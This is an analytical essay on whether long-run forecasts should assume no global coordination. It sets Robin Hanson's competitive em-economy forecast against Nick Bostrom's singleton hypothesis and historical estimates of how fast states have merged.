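# Treating lack of global coordination as the default in long-run forecasts

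## What the assumption says and what it decides

Long-run forecasts describe societies decades or centuries ahead. Forecasters usually suppose that some technology has arrived and then work out how people would live with it. To do this, they have to decide how much competition the future society will have. Competition pushes people, firms and states into things that few of them would choose for the group as a whole, such as longer working hours or larger armies. If somebody can stop this everywhere at once, the society may look more or less as its members want. If nobody can, the forecaster has to ask which ways of living will outcompete the others, and the answer determines how many inhabitants there are, how well they live and how hard they work.

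Global coordination means worldwide action by all the actors who matter that stops each of them from doing what would benefit it individually. Some forecasters assume there will be none unless someone shows it is likely. This rule is the competition default, and the economist Robin Hanson has applied it more fully than anyone else. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes the cities, jobs, families and laws of a world full of artificial workers, and usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. A different assumption would change much of the book, most clearly the workers' wages.

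### Workers that an owner can copy

The workers are ems, or whole brain emulations. An em is a computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would, and its owner can copy it like other software. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary is asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. The model would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it was missing.

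No ems exist. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had yet recorded every spike of every neuron in any animal's brain. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a software replica of a fruit fly's 139,255 neurons walking and grooming in a simulated body, but according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the replica cannot form memories. Hanson takes cheap ems as given and asks what would follow. Copying matters most for the economics. Hanson told Gizmodo that one could train a single em to be a good lawyer and then make a billion copies of it.

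Suppose that such workers earn 10 an hour and cost 2 an hour to run. An owner gains 8 an hour from each added copy, so owners add copies. The new copies compete for work and the wage falls, say by 1 for every thousand added. At a wage of 5, an owner still gains 3 an hour from another copy, so owners keep adding them until the wage nears 2. If they began with 1,000 copies, they now have almost 9,000. This is a Malthusian equilibrium, in which population has grown until wages only just cover the cost of staying alive or, for an em, of running. It is named after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. On Hanson's account, most humans before industry lived at about that level, as almost all animals do. Ems at that level would be poor, though they need not feel hunger or pain.

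If an authority enforced a worldwide limit of 4,000 copies, the wage would stop falling at 7, and each copy would bring in 5 more than it costs. With the same technology and the same demand for work, the world would have fewer than half as many workers, each earning three and a half times as much, as it would without the limit.

Other predictions in *The Age of Em* would change along with the wage. Hanson expects ems to work perhaps twelve hours a day and most wages to go to copies of the thousand most productive humans. Both predictions depend on competition that quickly removes anyone less productive, and a limit on copying could weaken that competition. The engineering predictions depend less on it. Running an em twice as fast would still cost about twice as much, and an em running at a thousand times human speed would still find it natural to control a body about a millimetre tall.

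### Why the owners do not simply stop

Together the owners make a profit of 20,000 an hour at 4,000 copies and nothing at 9,000. They may keep adding copies even if they notice this. In the smallest case that shows why, two owners supply all the copies and each runs either 2,000 or 3,000. The table gives their profits in thousands an hour, with the first owner's profit listed first.

| | Second owner runs 2,000 | Second owner runs 3,000 |
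|---|---|---|
| **First owner runs 2,000** | 10, 10 | 8, 12 |
| **First owner runs 3,000** | 12, 8 | 9, 9 |

If the second owner holds back, the first owner makes 12 by expanding and 10 by holding back. If the second owner expands, the first makes 9 by expanding and 8 by holding back. The second owner faces the same choice, so each earns more by expanding, whatever the other does. Both therefore expand and make 9 each, although each would have made 10 if both had held back.

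This is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, and any payoffs in that order create the same dilemma. T is the temptation payoff for defecting alone (here 12), R the reward when both cooperate (10), P the punishment when neither does (9), and S the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (8).

The prisoner's dilemma is a collective action problem, in which everyone in a group would do better if all acted in a certain way than if none did, but conflicting interests may prevent them from doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* contrasts this with a coordination problem in the narrow sense, where the parties want the same thing and lack only information, like two people who agree to meet at the cathedral and go to different cathedrals. The term can confuse readers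 because writers on the long-run future commonly use "coordination" for solving collective action problems. Better information alone will not solve those, since the two owners could know everything in the table and still expand.

The outcome gets worse with more owners. If each owner does the best it can given what the others do, two owners stop at 3,000 copies each and the wage settles at 5, while a hundred owners bring it down to about 2.09. An owner with 40 copies who adds one more beyond a total limit of 4,000 gains about 5 an hour from it and loses only about 0.04 on the other 40, because others bear nearly all of the loss from lower wages. David Hume made a similar point about draining a meadow, in a passage the encyclopedia quotes. Two neighbours can manage it because each sees that the project will collapse if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand can't because each looks for an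 excuse to leave the work to the others.

Some collective action problems are easier than the one in the table. In a city with no police, a person may find it worthwhile to join a local patrol, even though the same person would happily dodge the tax that pays for a large police force. A forecaster who treats every global problem as a prisoner's dilemma will therefore expect coordination to fail too often. Copying for profit does seem to be a prisoner's dilemma, at least while there are many owners.

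Even if most ems disliked being copied, that would do little to keep wages up. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, an early essay that calls ems uploads, describes a contract lawyer who would let someone pay for a copy of her if the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. Uploads who reason as she does will go on copying, "if not forcibly prevented", until the wage reaches the lowest that they will accept. The argument needs only a few such uploads, though a footnote adds that there must be enough that they cannot conspire to keep their wages up. Hanson's later book keeps this condition. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted in a review for Econlib, Hanson assumes that ems "have not organized to avoid competing with each other". *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, similarly describes wages falling to about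 the price of the machine substitute where regulation is low and no single agent has taken over the world. In these forecasts, low wages follow from the combination of cheap copying and a lack of coordination.

### Four things that coordination can mean

"Coordination" covers several arrangements that work in different ways, so a forecaster who expects it to fail should say which arrangement they mean.

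A world government changes the payoffs by force. In the table, it could do this with a fine of 3,000 an hour on any owner who runs 3,000 copies. Expanding would then bring 9 instead of 12, or 6 instead of 9, so holding back would pay better whatever the other owner did. This is Thomas Hobbes's remedy for civil disorder, applied to the planet. It works only if the government can find the copies. Hanson warned in 1994 that people might copy in secret even under a world government, perhaps using cryptography to hide. *The Age of Em* allows that strong global regulation of copying could keep wages up, but only with strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses the broader term "singleton" for any world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, of which a world government is one example.

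Under a treaty, states remain separate and promise one another to restrict something. With no authority above them, they face the same problem as the owners, because each state may gain by letting its own firms copy while the others hold theirs back. Each state also has to police its own territory. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* treats strong agreements of this kind separately from world government because either could in principle stop competitive pressure.

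States may also adopt similar rules without promising each other anything, because their voters share a fear or their officials copy one another. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, apparently at a cost to their own economies. If every country that mattered banned copying ems without a treaty, owners everywhere would still have to stop. But a country that later changed its mind would break no promise, and the others would have no agreed way to respond.

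Sellers can make private agreements without a state. Hanson suggests in a 1994 essay that some families of copies, each descended from one person, might decide centrally how many copies to make in order to control prices. In the example above, a family with no rivals in its trade would stop at 4,500 copies, and the wage would stay at 6.50. But a family can govern only its own members. Once a second family can do the same job, the two are again in the situation shown in the table. To hold the wage up worldwide, they would need a cartel, a group of competing sellers who agree to limit output, fix prices or divide markets.

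Evidence about one of these arrangements may be of little use in predicting another. For example, a record of broken price-fixing deals would not help a forecaster much to predict whether parliaments will keep copying each other's bans.

### Where, and for how long

Most real restrictions cover only one territory, so a forecaster has to ask whether a local restriction is enough to change the outcome. Suppose one country limits its owners to 2,000 copies while the rest of the world has no limit. Owners elsewhere add copies until they have almost 7,000, and the wage still nears 2, because ems can easily do office work across borders. The limit changes who owns the copies but little else. The country could protect wages at home by also shutting out foreign em labour, provided that it could survive beside neighbours whose economies had grown much larger. Assadi discusses one condition that would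 help it survive, a strong defensive advantage. Where attack is hard enough, local rulers can ignore competition and run their territory as they like, without any global coordination. Conditions would then differ between territories, and a forecast might still be right about how most ems live but wrong about whole countries.

Hanson argued in 1994 that without world government or strong agreements among many states, some country would eventually develop uploads, so a ban elsewhere would only delay the change. But because computers would keep getting cheaper during the delay, he expected the eventual transition to be more sudden and the first uploads to have a bigger lead over those who came later.

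How long a restriction must hold to count as lasting depends on the period the forecast covers. Hanson's patterns from earlier eras roughly suggest that the next era would last only a year or two of calendar time. A ban that held for twenty years and then collapsed would delay that era but might leave most of the description accurate. A limit on copying that held for the era's first two years would make the wage prediction wrong for the entire era. However, the typical em in the book runs about a thousand times faster than a human, so a two-year agreement would have to hold through about two thousand years of experience for the ems it restrained.

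### Three positions

Hanson treats strong competition as the default. On The Not Unreasonable Podcast, he called the expectation that it will continue "one of the most robust things we can use to predict outcomes". Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, which could end unwanted competition at the top level. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen, and considers it an open question whether humanity will avoid it. A forecaster who agrees with Assadi has no default to assume.

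## The case for starting from competition

Hanson described a world of copied workers in 1994, defended the description in 2006 and expanded it into a book in 2016. He assumed weak coordination each time, but his reasons changed somewhat.

In 1994, Hanson stated the lack of global coordination as a condition of his forecast. He expected a strong political reaction, because voters were already upset about genetic modification and competition from foreign workers, and he acknowledged that governments might ban uploading altogether. He described a world with uploads anyway because he thought partial bans would only delay it.

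The bioethicist James Hughes later accused Hanson of leaving politics out, and in 2006 the two argued about this for several weeks on the email list of the World Transhumanist Association, whose members favoured using technology to extend human abilities. Hanson replied that he had followed ordinary practice in economics. Economists first build the simplest model that captures a situation, which Hanson called a baseline, and then vary it to test different policies. The simplest model usually has little regulation. He added that "actual regulation is usually light", an empirical claim that someone could dispute while accepting the method.

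In his conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) gave the further reason that economists predict most reliably when they assume competition and little regulation. He said he was not ruling out regulation or concentrations of power, but that only "very draconian intervention globally" could stop wages from falling.

*The Age of Em* treats lack of coordination as both a starting point for analysis and a likely outcome. In passages that Caplan quoted for Econlib, Hanson looks for what is likely "if no special effort is made to avoid it". He argues that people can't usefully discuss how to change the future until they know where it would go otherwise. He also warns against overestimating how much anyone can change it, and admits that the book breaks a taboo by assuming that "our social systems will mostly fail to prevent outcomes that many find lamentable". His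 examples include robots dominating the world and humans losing the ability to earn wages. He thinks that once people see something as a problem for society to solve, they tolerate talk of failure only when it is meant to scare others into trying harder.

The book considers other possibilities, including laws against copying and stronger global governance, only briefly and near the end. A scenario built this way could be a prediction or only a baseline for comparison. Hanson expected his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held, and for at least 10% once he allowed for the chance that they would not.

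### Poor workers are easier to predict

Competition also lets a forecaster say more. Hanson explained why to Wright in *Robin Hanson on Distant Futures and Aliens*, an episode of The Not Unreasonable Podcast. To predict what rich people will do, you have to know what they will want, and wants change. Poor people have to do what keeps them alive, so someone who knows what survival takes can predict much of their behaviour without knowing what they want. Hanson therefore thinks he can say more about ems than about humans fifty years from now, who will probably still be rich.

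This is a good reason to study a competitive world, but it doesn't show that the world will be competitive. Ems are poor in Hanson's forecast because nobody limits copying. If somebody did, ems would be richer and their wishes would matter again.

Hanson's argument from history also supports starting from competition. Typical incomes have risen well above the Malthusian level only in the last few centuries, because people became much better at producing goods but hardly any faster at having children. With ems, a factory could produce workers as quickly as it produces machines. If Hanson is right about this history, slow human reproduction kept wages above subsistence by accident, without any global effort to keep them there. No institution is ready to take over when that protection goes.

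### Nobody drives the train

Hanson had given 79 talks about the book by the time he wrote *No One Rules The World* on his blog, Overcoming Bias. The mistake he met most often was failing to appreciate how hard coordination is. People told him that such a future could not happen because most of the public would reject it if asked. When he asked what would stop it, they usually said a revolution.

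Hanson answers that revolutions are rare and often fail, and that the present world already has many features that majorities dislike. People seem to know this about the present but forget it when they think about the future. He explains the difference with construal level theory, which describes how people think about near and distant things. People know few details about distant things, so they think about them more abstractly, with more confidence in their theories and more attention to basic values than to practical obstacles. Coordination is difficult mostly for practical reasons. It needs large organisations, which Hanson calls "often weak, random, expensive, and out of control".

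Similarly, he writes that new technology has so far mostly appeared whenever someone somewhere wanted it enough, whatever the rest of the world thought. On the podcast he compared history to a fast train that humanity has not been driving. The first person to make an em has some reason for it, and so does the hundredth person, who makes a hundred, but no one ever chooses to have a billion of them.

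Hanson offers this as a generalisation without counting cases, and it would be hard to test. A technology that governments stopped early may leave little trace, and one can always explain a technology's absence by saying that nobody wanted it enough. The claim is also about where a technology first appears, which matters less if governments can still control how far it spreads. Nuclear power appeared because a few countries wanted it, but many countries later restricted it heavily. To argue that ems would spread from one country to the rest of the world, Hanson needs some reason why restraint elsewhere would fail.

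### Why the reluctance of most people would not help

One reason to start from competition is selection. Hanson noted in 1994 that the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States, had averaged nine children per family for a century. If such a group began as 1% of a population and everyone else only replaced themselves, it would nearly equal the rest after three generations, provided that its children kept their parents' habits. Among humans this takes most of a century, and much can change in that time, but uploads could multiply as fast as factories built hardware for them. Investors would speed up the selection, because each new copy would need a loan, and capable people willing to work for the least would be the most likely to repay.

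In *The Age of Em*, Hanson concludes that half-measures to control reproduction may not even be partial solutions. If some people can evade a limit, they leave more descendants, and the limit restrains a shrinking share of the population. If a government hands out the right to reproduce according to political power, it favours those who are best at getting power. In his view, only forceful control of almost all reproduction everywhere would end this selection.

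That conclusion seems a little too strong. An imperfect limit can hold if enforcers find evaders faster than the evaders multiply. If hidden copies doubled every month and inspectors then shut down 60% of them, the hidden population would shrink by a fifth each month. Hanson could reply that the survivors would be those best at hiding, so inspectors would find a smaller share each time. Whether the limit held would then depend on whether inspection or concealment improved faster, which selection alone does not determine.

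The psychiatrist Scott Alexander accepts much of Hanson's reasoning and finds the result frightening. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, he notes that a lightly regulated em economy could run on copies of the 1% of people who are willing, even if the other 99% are morally horrified. It may need far fewer than 1%. In a chapter summary for *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that a thousand scanned humans competing for jobs, along with a thousand useful adjustments to their minds, would be enough to bring almost all wages within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware.

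Hanson expects most wages to go to a thousand clans, each made up of all the copies of one person. That is few enough to raise some doubt about the book's assumption that ems have not organised to avoid competing. He also expects ems to trust their clans more than humans trust their families, and clans to negotiate over labour on their members' behalf. So an agreement to hold wages up would need the consent of about a thousand parties, even with trillions of workers. That is still a great many for a cartel, and a clan that stayed out could train copies for any trade in which the others had raised the price. Caplan's argument that employers would choose docile people to copy is another reason to doubt that ems would organise.

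Alexander also worries more generally about Hanson's frequent assumption that a more competitive future will move towards the most efficient institutions, calling it "a dangerous assumption for futurology". His example is the engineer John Watkins, who predicted in 1900 that English would drop the letters C, X and Q as inefficient. Alexander judged only eight of Watkins's 28 predictions even somewhat correct.

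Hanson wrote in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that Alexander's review accepted nearly everything within the book's main focus and disagreed mainly about how likely and how good such a world would be. This summary leaves out the remark about Watkins and understates how differently the two men think competition would work out. Alexander expects employers to strip away sexual desire and wandering attention until ems are barely human. Hanson replies that workers who take breaks produce more, that wandering minds notice hidden problems, and that love helps people maintain useful relationships. He expects competition to keep and adapt most of these traits. Both men assume strong competition and still disagree this much, so the assumption determines less of the forecast than it may seem to.

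### How fast one holdout could overtake the rest

Hanson's other reason is economic growth. In answers to readers on Reddit, collected in Afflictor's *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild*, he predicted that most places would move slowly on ems, with commissions, reports and small trials. A few would let ems go wild, "perhaps just due to neglect", and would quickly grow to dominate the world economy.

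Suppose one jurisdiction produces 0.5% of world output, roughly Singapore's share, and allows ems. Its output doubles every month, while everyone else's stays constant.

| Months after the start | Holdout's output | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 99.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 99.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 99.5 |
| 6 | 32 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 128 | 99.5 |

The two are equal when 0.5 × 2^t = 99.5, where t is the number of months. This gives a t of about 7.6. The starting size makes little difference, since a jurisdiction a tenth as large would need only about 3.3 more months. So a ban that nearly everyone joined would not be enough, even if the country left out was very small.

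The growth rate matters far more. Hanson gets his figure of one month partly from manufacturing. Some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in about five weeks. Factories today also produce goods worth as much as the factory itself within a few months. The whole economy takes about 15 years to double because it also needs people, which factories can't make. Hanson also assumes that the next era will speed up growth by about as much as farming and industry did, which gives a doubling time of a week to a month.

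Caplan, in a second piece for Econlib (2016), called the growth forecast Hanson's "single craziest claim". He thinks that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow such an economy, and that something as simple as zoning might be enough. He expected Hanson to answer that ems would start wherever the rules were friendliest, but argued that even those places have plenty of rules, especially for technologies that threaten those in power. This objection doesn't depend on global coordination, because if every country has its own obstacles, together they could slow growth worldwide without anyone planning it.

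Hanson replied that similar obstacles probably delayed farming and industry but did not stop them. He asked whether obstacles would last when overcoming them "might quickly allow a city or nation to dominate the world". Caplan answered that an economy that keeps doubling every month has to overcome one bottleneck after another, at an accelerating pace. He thought a one-in-a-million chance of monthly doubling was generous, even if ems arrived.

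Neither of them had much evidence about an economy that can manufacture its own workers, and one in a million seems far too confident. But the case for a holdout depends heavily on which of them is closer to right. Caplan said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. If everyone else's economy kept doubling every 15 years and the holdout's grew at twice that rate, the holdout would need more than a century to catch up. The others would have plenty of time to respond, or to change their minds and copy it.

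The calculation also assumes that the others cannot coerce the holdout. After four months the holdout is only 8% of their size, and they could blockade it, cut its cables or attack it. Hanson expects ems to crowd into a few dense cities, which would be easy targets. One powerful state might coerce the holdout alone, so the holdout could fail without any global coordination. Hanson told his Reddit readers that there might be conflict but that the places allowing ems would eventually win, though he did not say how those places would survive the early months.

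The holdout would have some advantages. An em running at a thousand times human speed would gain more than three hundred years of experience in four months, which it could use to prepare a defence. An embargo would also be a collective action problem, since each outside country could profit by selling the holdout the energy and materials it needed. The holdout argument is therefore strongest if growth is very fast and the other countries are slow to notice or unwilling to use force.

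### Whether politics would step in

Hughes thought Hanson had underrated government. In his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), he had called the upload forecast a "dismal, elitist utopia". In the 2006 debate, he listed laws a democracy might pass. It could limit everyone to fifty hours of work a week and ban drugs or chips that make workers loyal, much as governments once outlawed serfdom. It could also require uploads to spend at least 30% of their computing time on themselves. He supported limits on upload reproduction too, and said he would want strong regulation to slow growth if it became as fast as Hanson forecast.

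Hanson answered that regulators could raise wages far above the cost of hardware only by preventing most possible uploads from existing. This would take population controls "far more Draconian than those in China today", at a time when China still limited most urban couples to one child.

Hanson gave an example to show why enforcement would be hard. In it, running an upload costs $1 a year, the legal minimum wage is $100 a year, and an upload named John Smith wants to start a business with 10,000 workers. Paying them legally would cost him $1,000,000 a year, while secretly running 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 plus the expense of hiding the computers, and the copies wouldn't complain. To catch him, inspectors might have to check every computer that could run uploads efficiently, or work out how many people each product must have taken to make. Enforcement would also require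 preventing "free wage zones" abroad, so Hanson concluded that it would need global governance, and Hughes replied, "Here we agree."

The higher the legal wage, the more John saves by cheating. He would save at most $10,000 a year with a minimum of $2, and at most $990,000 with a minimum of $100. Hanson found it hard to imagine regulation raising wages more than about tenfold, from $1 to $10 a year for example. He did not derive that limit, and a tenfold rise would matter more than he seemed to think. Ten dollars a year would still be very low by present standards, as he said, but an upload that needs only one dollar to live would have nine left over. If ems earned ten times subsistence, many of the book's predictions about long hours and hard selection might not hold.

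Hughes also addressed enforcement, using speed limits as an example. He broke the limit every day on his way to work but had received only two tickets in ten years, because Connecticut could not afford enough police to catch everyone. If every car carried a tracker, the state could enforce the limit cheaply and voters could decide whether they really wanted it. He expected better technology to do the same for laws on uploads, though he granted that democracies can spend heavily on enforcement and lose liberties for little gain. This seems a fair reply to the claim that enforcement must be too expensive, but it doesn't explain how rival countries would come to enforce the same law. Most of what Hughes said also concerned what governments should do rather than what they were likely to do.

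They would also have to agree on whom the law should protect. When Hughes proposed taking from the rich and giving to the poor, Hanson asked who the poor were. A much-copied upload might have very little money while its clan was the richest. Humans would have far higher incomes than uploads but would need more to live on. Hanson counted eight classes by sorting everyone as human or upload, rich or poor, and copied often or seldom. Hughes admitted that the question troubled him and that he had no settled answer. States with different mixes of these classes would probably find it even harder to agree on one rule.

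Some people might not want to stop the change. Hanson argued in 1994 that most people could benefit if they owned shares in the new economy, and that politicians would do better to tax uploads than to ban them. Caplan went further and called the result a comforting future for humans, who would be like shareholders in a firm that other people run. Hughes doubted that most people would trust such a promise, and expected them to work hard for a ban if they came to believe the forecast. Hanson also warned that humans would have to buy their assets before they lost their wages. People with few savings could not do that, so they would have good reason to resist even if average wealth rose.

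Hanson accepts that coordination could limit competition. He told Wright that one could challenge his forecast by showing that, before ems arrive, people will learn to foresee such changes, decide together whether they want them and carry out the decision. He thinks that a central government could hold back many kinds of competition across a planet or a solar system, but that this would become much less feasible once colonists left for other stars. Since he expects the em era to take place on Earth, probably within about a century, his case depends on people not building such a government before then.

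## The case for expecting the world to unite

Hanson's forecast of low wages could fail if, before ems arrived, people built a central government strong enough to hold back competition. Bostrom thinks a singleton, which could hold back competition in this way, will probably form one day. He calls this prediction the singleton hypothesis, though he grants that the question is open.

A singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it must control major features of its territory, such as taxes and who holds which land. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

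The definition also covers arrangements that few people would call governments. One of Bostrom's examples is a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow it and can check who else does, staying out becomes a disadvantage, so the rest join out of self-interest. If the code is detailed enough to direct what the whole society does, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton, even though nobody is in charge. The hypothesis could therefore come true without a world government, but nearly all the historical evidence is about states.

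Any singleton could solve global coordination problems, but it might not choose to. Bostrom says singletons could be good, bad or neutral. For example, one might limit the copying of ems, while another might allow as much copying as owners wanted.

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argues that nothing smaller than a singleton would be enough. A single country could tax or ban ways of living it disliked, but unless those rules also made it more productive, it would fall behind countries without them. Selection would then continue between countries instead of within them. The restrained countries would shrink in importance or drop their rules, perhaps in advance if they foresaw this. A singleton would have no rivals to overtake it. Assadi thinks that strong treaties or strong defences might also be enough. Even if people do need a singleton, the argument doesn't show that they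 will build one, since people often fail to build what they need.

### Why Bostrom expects one

Bostrom relies partly on history. Hunter-gatherer bands gave way to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now there are regional alliances and international organisations as well. If this trend continues, it ends in a singleton.

He also expects technology to help, since better surveillance, reliable lie detection and faster communication could make a singleton easier to form, although cryptography could make central control harder as more of life moves online. A single agency might gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in artificial intelligence or nanotechnology and use that lead to stop anyone else from catching up.

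Shared danger could create support for a singleton too. Bostrom points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and he thinks another catastrophe could speed up the move toward one. The political scientist Alexander Wendt goes much further in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003). He argues that people and states struggle to make others recognise them, and that war tends to become more destructive as long as states have no authority above them. He expects the two together to push states into collective security and finally into a world state. He guessed that this would happen within 100 years, though he said his argument did not depend on the date.

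*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) recounts that after the Second World War, Albert Einstein and other prominent Americans called for an immediate world state because they believed nothing else could prevent a third war fought with atomic weapons. The campaign went on until as late as 1950 but produced no world state. The danger was about as vivid as it could be, so this is fairly good evidence that fear alone is not enough to unite the world.

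### Five thousand years of merging

Several researchers have measured the historical trend and extended it. A plain count of states gives Russia and Monaco the same weight, so Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, used an "effective number" that political scientists also use for counting parties:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Here each s is one state's share of the world's land. If four states hold 45%, 29%, 21% and 5%, the squares add up to about 0.333, so N is about 3. The smallest state hardly affects the result. If one state holds all the land, N is 1.

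Taagepera measured areas in historical atlases. He estimated that N was close to a million before the first states formed, and found that it had fallen to 24 by 1995. The best-fitting curve is N = 1300 × e^(−0.0019t), where t is the year AD. It halves about every 365 years and reaches 1 around 3800. A curve based on shares of population instead of land reaches 1 in 4300, and one that combines the two does so in about 4000. Actual values have been up to ten times higher or lower than the area curve. Even if N stayed ten times below that curve, it would not reach 1 until about 2600.

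In a 2005 lecture, *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that the world had about half a million independent political units in 1500 BC, most of them villages, and 193 at the time he spoke. Chase-Dunn and Inoue (2010), in *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy*, report that Carneiro projected a single government by 2300, and also give dates from Raoul Naroll and Louis Marano. Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004), in *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, fitted a curve to the political integration of 289 archaeological cases covering 12,000 years. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) extrapolated the growth of the largest state in their book chapter *How Top States Have Become Larger*. In another chapter, *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, they return to the effective number of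 states.

| Forecast | What the forecaster extended | Date of a single world state |
|---|---|---|
| Naroll (1967) | Historical trends | 40% chance by 2125, 95% by 2750 |
| Carneiro | Number of independent units | 2300 |
| Marano (1973) | Area of the largest empire | About 3500 |
| Taagepera | Effective number | 3800 by area, 4300 by population |
| *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* | Effective number | 3700 by area, 5000 by population |
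| Taagepera and Nemčok | Largest state's share of the world | 4400 by area, 5300 by population |
| Peregrine and colleagues | Political integration | By 5000 |

The two earliest forecasts are the weakest. Naroll assumed that there would always be a state at least as large as the Soviet Union. Carneiro's date requires the fall in the number of states to speed up a great deal. At a constant rate through his own two figures, the world would not reach one state until about 4350. In an interview published with the lecture, he said more cautiously that a world state would take "hundreds of years, maybe thousands".

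The later dates are uncertain too. Taagepera's population-based estimate changed by 700 years between his two studies. His curve also eventually falls to half a state, which is impossible, so the trend must change at some point, possibly before the effective number of states reaches 1. An effective number near 1 would not guarantee a singleton either. If one state held 95% of the land, the effective number would be about 1.1, and the remaining 5% could still contain the kind of holdout that Hanson expects to outgrow everyone else.

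By area, at least, the breakup of the European empires doesn't refute the trend. In 1925, when the British Empire was at its largest, N fell to 9, far below the curve's value of about 34. By 1995 N had risen to 24, but the curve's value was 29, so the world was still slightly more concentrated than the trend predicts.

The population figures are much less favourable. N by population had already fallen to about 5 by AD 100, and it had no lasting fall over the next nineteen centuries. It was about 5 again after 1800 and had risen to 15 by 1995, when the curve gives about 6. Some of the recent rise came from births rather than politics, because China's share of the world's population dropped from 37% in 1800 to 21% in 1995. Meanwhile, states gained area partly by claiming sparsely populated land, such as the Canadian tundra and the Australian desert. Taagepera notes that almost no unclaimed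 land is left, so a state would have to take land from another to set a new record. Population is probably the better measure for this question, since a singleton has to control people and not just territory.

The data support Bostrom on communication. Taagepera found a sudden increase in the size of states around 600 BC, when Persia began to use relay stations to carry messages, and another after about 1600, which the telegraph later helped to sustain.

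### Why the merging may stop short of one state

Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura (2016), in *Globalization and Political Structure*, look more closely at the last two centuries. The number of sovereign states fell from 125 in 1820 to 54 just before the First World War, then rose to more than 190 today. Trade grew both while the number of states was falling and while it was rising. It went from about 2% of world output in 1820 to 8% a century later, and after a fall between the wars it passed 20% by 2010.

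Gancia and colleagues argue that states can stop borders from getting in the way of trade in two ways. They can merge, but a bigger state has to give the same schools and welfare system to people who want different ones. Or they can stay separate and set common market rules through a union above them. This second level of government is expensive, so it is worth having only when there is a lot of trade to gain. Once it exists, states no longer need to be large and can split up. In their data since 1870, rising trade predicted larger territories before international unions existed and smaller ones afterwards.

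If they are right, the number of states is a poor guide to how much the world can coordinate, because common rules could cover the whole planet even as that number rose. But their model assumes that people everywhere want much the same market rules and disagree only about public services. That may be reasonable for rules about enforcing contracts, but a limit on copying workers is also a market rule, and Hanson and Hughes argued about rules of that kind for weeks.

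Nationalism also works against large states. Carneiro notes that groups resent being part of a larger unit and try to break away. In about 1560, a small chiefdom that Coosa had conquered, in what is now Georgia, stopped paying tribute, and Coosa asked Spanish soldiers to help regain control of it. Half a century later, Powhatan, a chief in Virginia, handled the same problem by replacing local chiefs with his brothers and sons. Modern empires found no lasting solution. Chase-Dunn and Inoue describe two large waves of decolonisation, in which the European principle of national self-determination spread to the colonies and the number of states began to rise after a long fall.

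A world state could still come about by conquest, which is how most of the merging happened. Carneiro argues that states first formed where the losers of a war had nowhere to go. In the Amazon forest, defeated villagers could move away and start again, but on the coast of Peru, deserts surrounded each river valley, so the losers had to stay and submit. The whole Earth now resembles one of those valleys, because the losers of a war for control of it would have nowhere else to go, at least until people can leave the planet.

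However, conquest has become harder to complete. Napoleonic France and twentieth-century Germany both tried to take over the other leading powers, and coalitions defeated them. Nuclear weapons let even a poor country resist. Assadi points out that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its influence. He suggests that a coalition with 5% of world output might be able to resist one with the other 95%. This could change if one country learned to block nuclear missiles and the others did not.

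Carneiro also told an interviewer that societies never give up their sovereignty voluntarily. "Never" is too strong, since members of the European Union have handed over some of their powers. But if he is mostly right, Wendt's argument has a serious problem, because the weapons that make a world state look most necessary also block conquest, the usual way of forming larger states.

### Whether a world state would last

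Some scholars think a world state would fall apart because it would have no enemies. The argument starts from multilevel selection, the theory that selection acts on groups as well as individuals. *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies* quotes a short version of the theory: "Selfishness beats altruism within groups. Altruistic groups beat selfish groups." Inside any state, people who take more than they contribute tend to do well, and cooperation gradually decays. Normally a more cooperative neighbour then conquers or replaces the state. A world state would have no neighbours, so nothing would reverse the decay.

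Chase-Dunn and Inoue reply that states also form for internal reasons, such as population pressure and class conflict, and that institutions can change how groups compete. They add that preventing war may be the best reason to build a world state. These are fair points about how a world state might form, but they are less relevant to how it would hold together. Chase-Dunn and Inoue also note that even the so-called universal empires had other peoples at their borders, so a world state has no real precedent.

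Bostrom thinks a singleton might last forever if surveillance and mind control let it stop every challenge from within. He mentions this only briefly, but it greatly affects how likely a singleton is in the long run. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any century that a singleton forms. If it can never break up, the chance that one exists passes 50% after 14 centuries and keeps rising towards 100%.

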